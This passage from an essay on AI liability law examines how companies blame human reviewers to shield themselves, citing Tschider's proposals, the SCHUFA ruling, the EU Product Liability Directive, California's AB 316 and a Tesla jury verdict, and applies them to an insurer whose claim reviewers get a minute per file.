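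Tschider would ask who could best have anticipated the problem, usually the company that designed and tested the system. She would also let claimants obtain the company's documents by showing how the AI probably hurt them, without first proving exactly what went wrong inside it. In the long run, she wants legislation that shifts liability from the humans in the loop to the humans outside it.

Several of the newer laws already weaken the shield. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a scoring company couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the bank. Under the Product Liability Directive, a maker's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because a third party's mistake also contributed, so a developer couldn't reduce what it owed an injured patient by blaming the reviewer. The directive does allow a reduction when the victim was at fault, which leaves Tschider's worry about customers who must supervise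 their own products largely unanswered. AB 316 leaves more of the shield in place because it still allows defendants to argue that others were at fault. The shield can also fail without a new statute, as it did when the Miami jury heard such an argument and still assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility.

Blaming the reviewer also protects some companies better than others. It helps the developer, which doesn't employ her, but the insurer still has to pay the claimant because employers are generally liable for mistakes their employees make at work. Blaming her can still help the insurer with a regulator, because a careless employee is easier to explain than a policy of careless review.

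Moving all the liability to the developer would mean the insurer paid nothing for wrong denials, so it would have even less reason to hire more reviewers. The developer also didn't choose to allow a minute per claim and may have advised against it. Tschider's humans outside the loop therefore have to include the claims director as well as the engineers, and a court would need evidence of which of them knew that nobody was reading the files.
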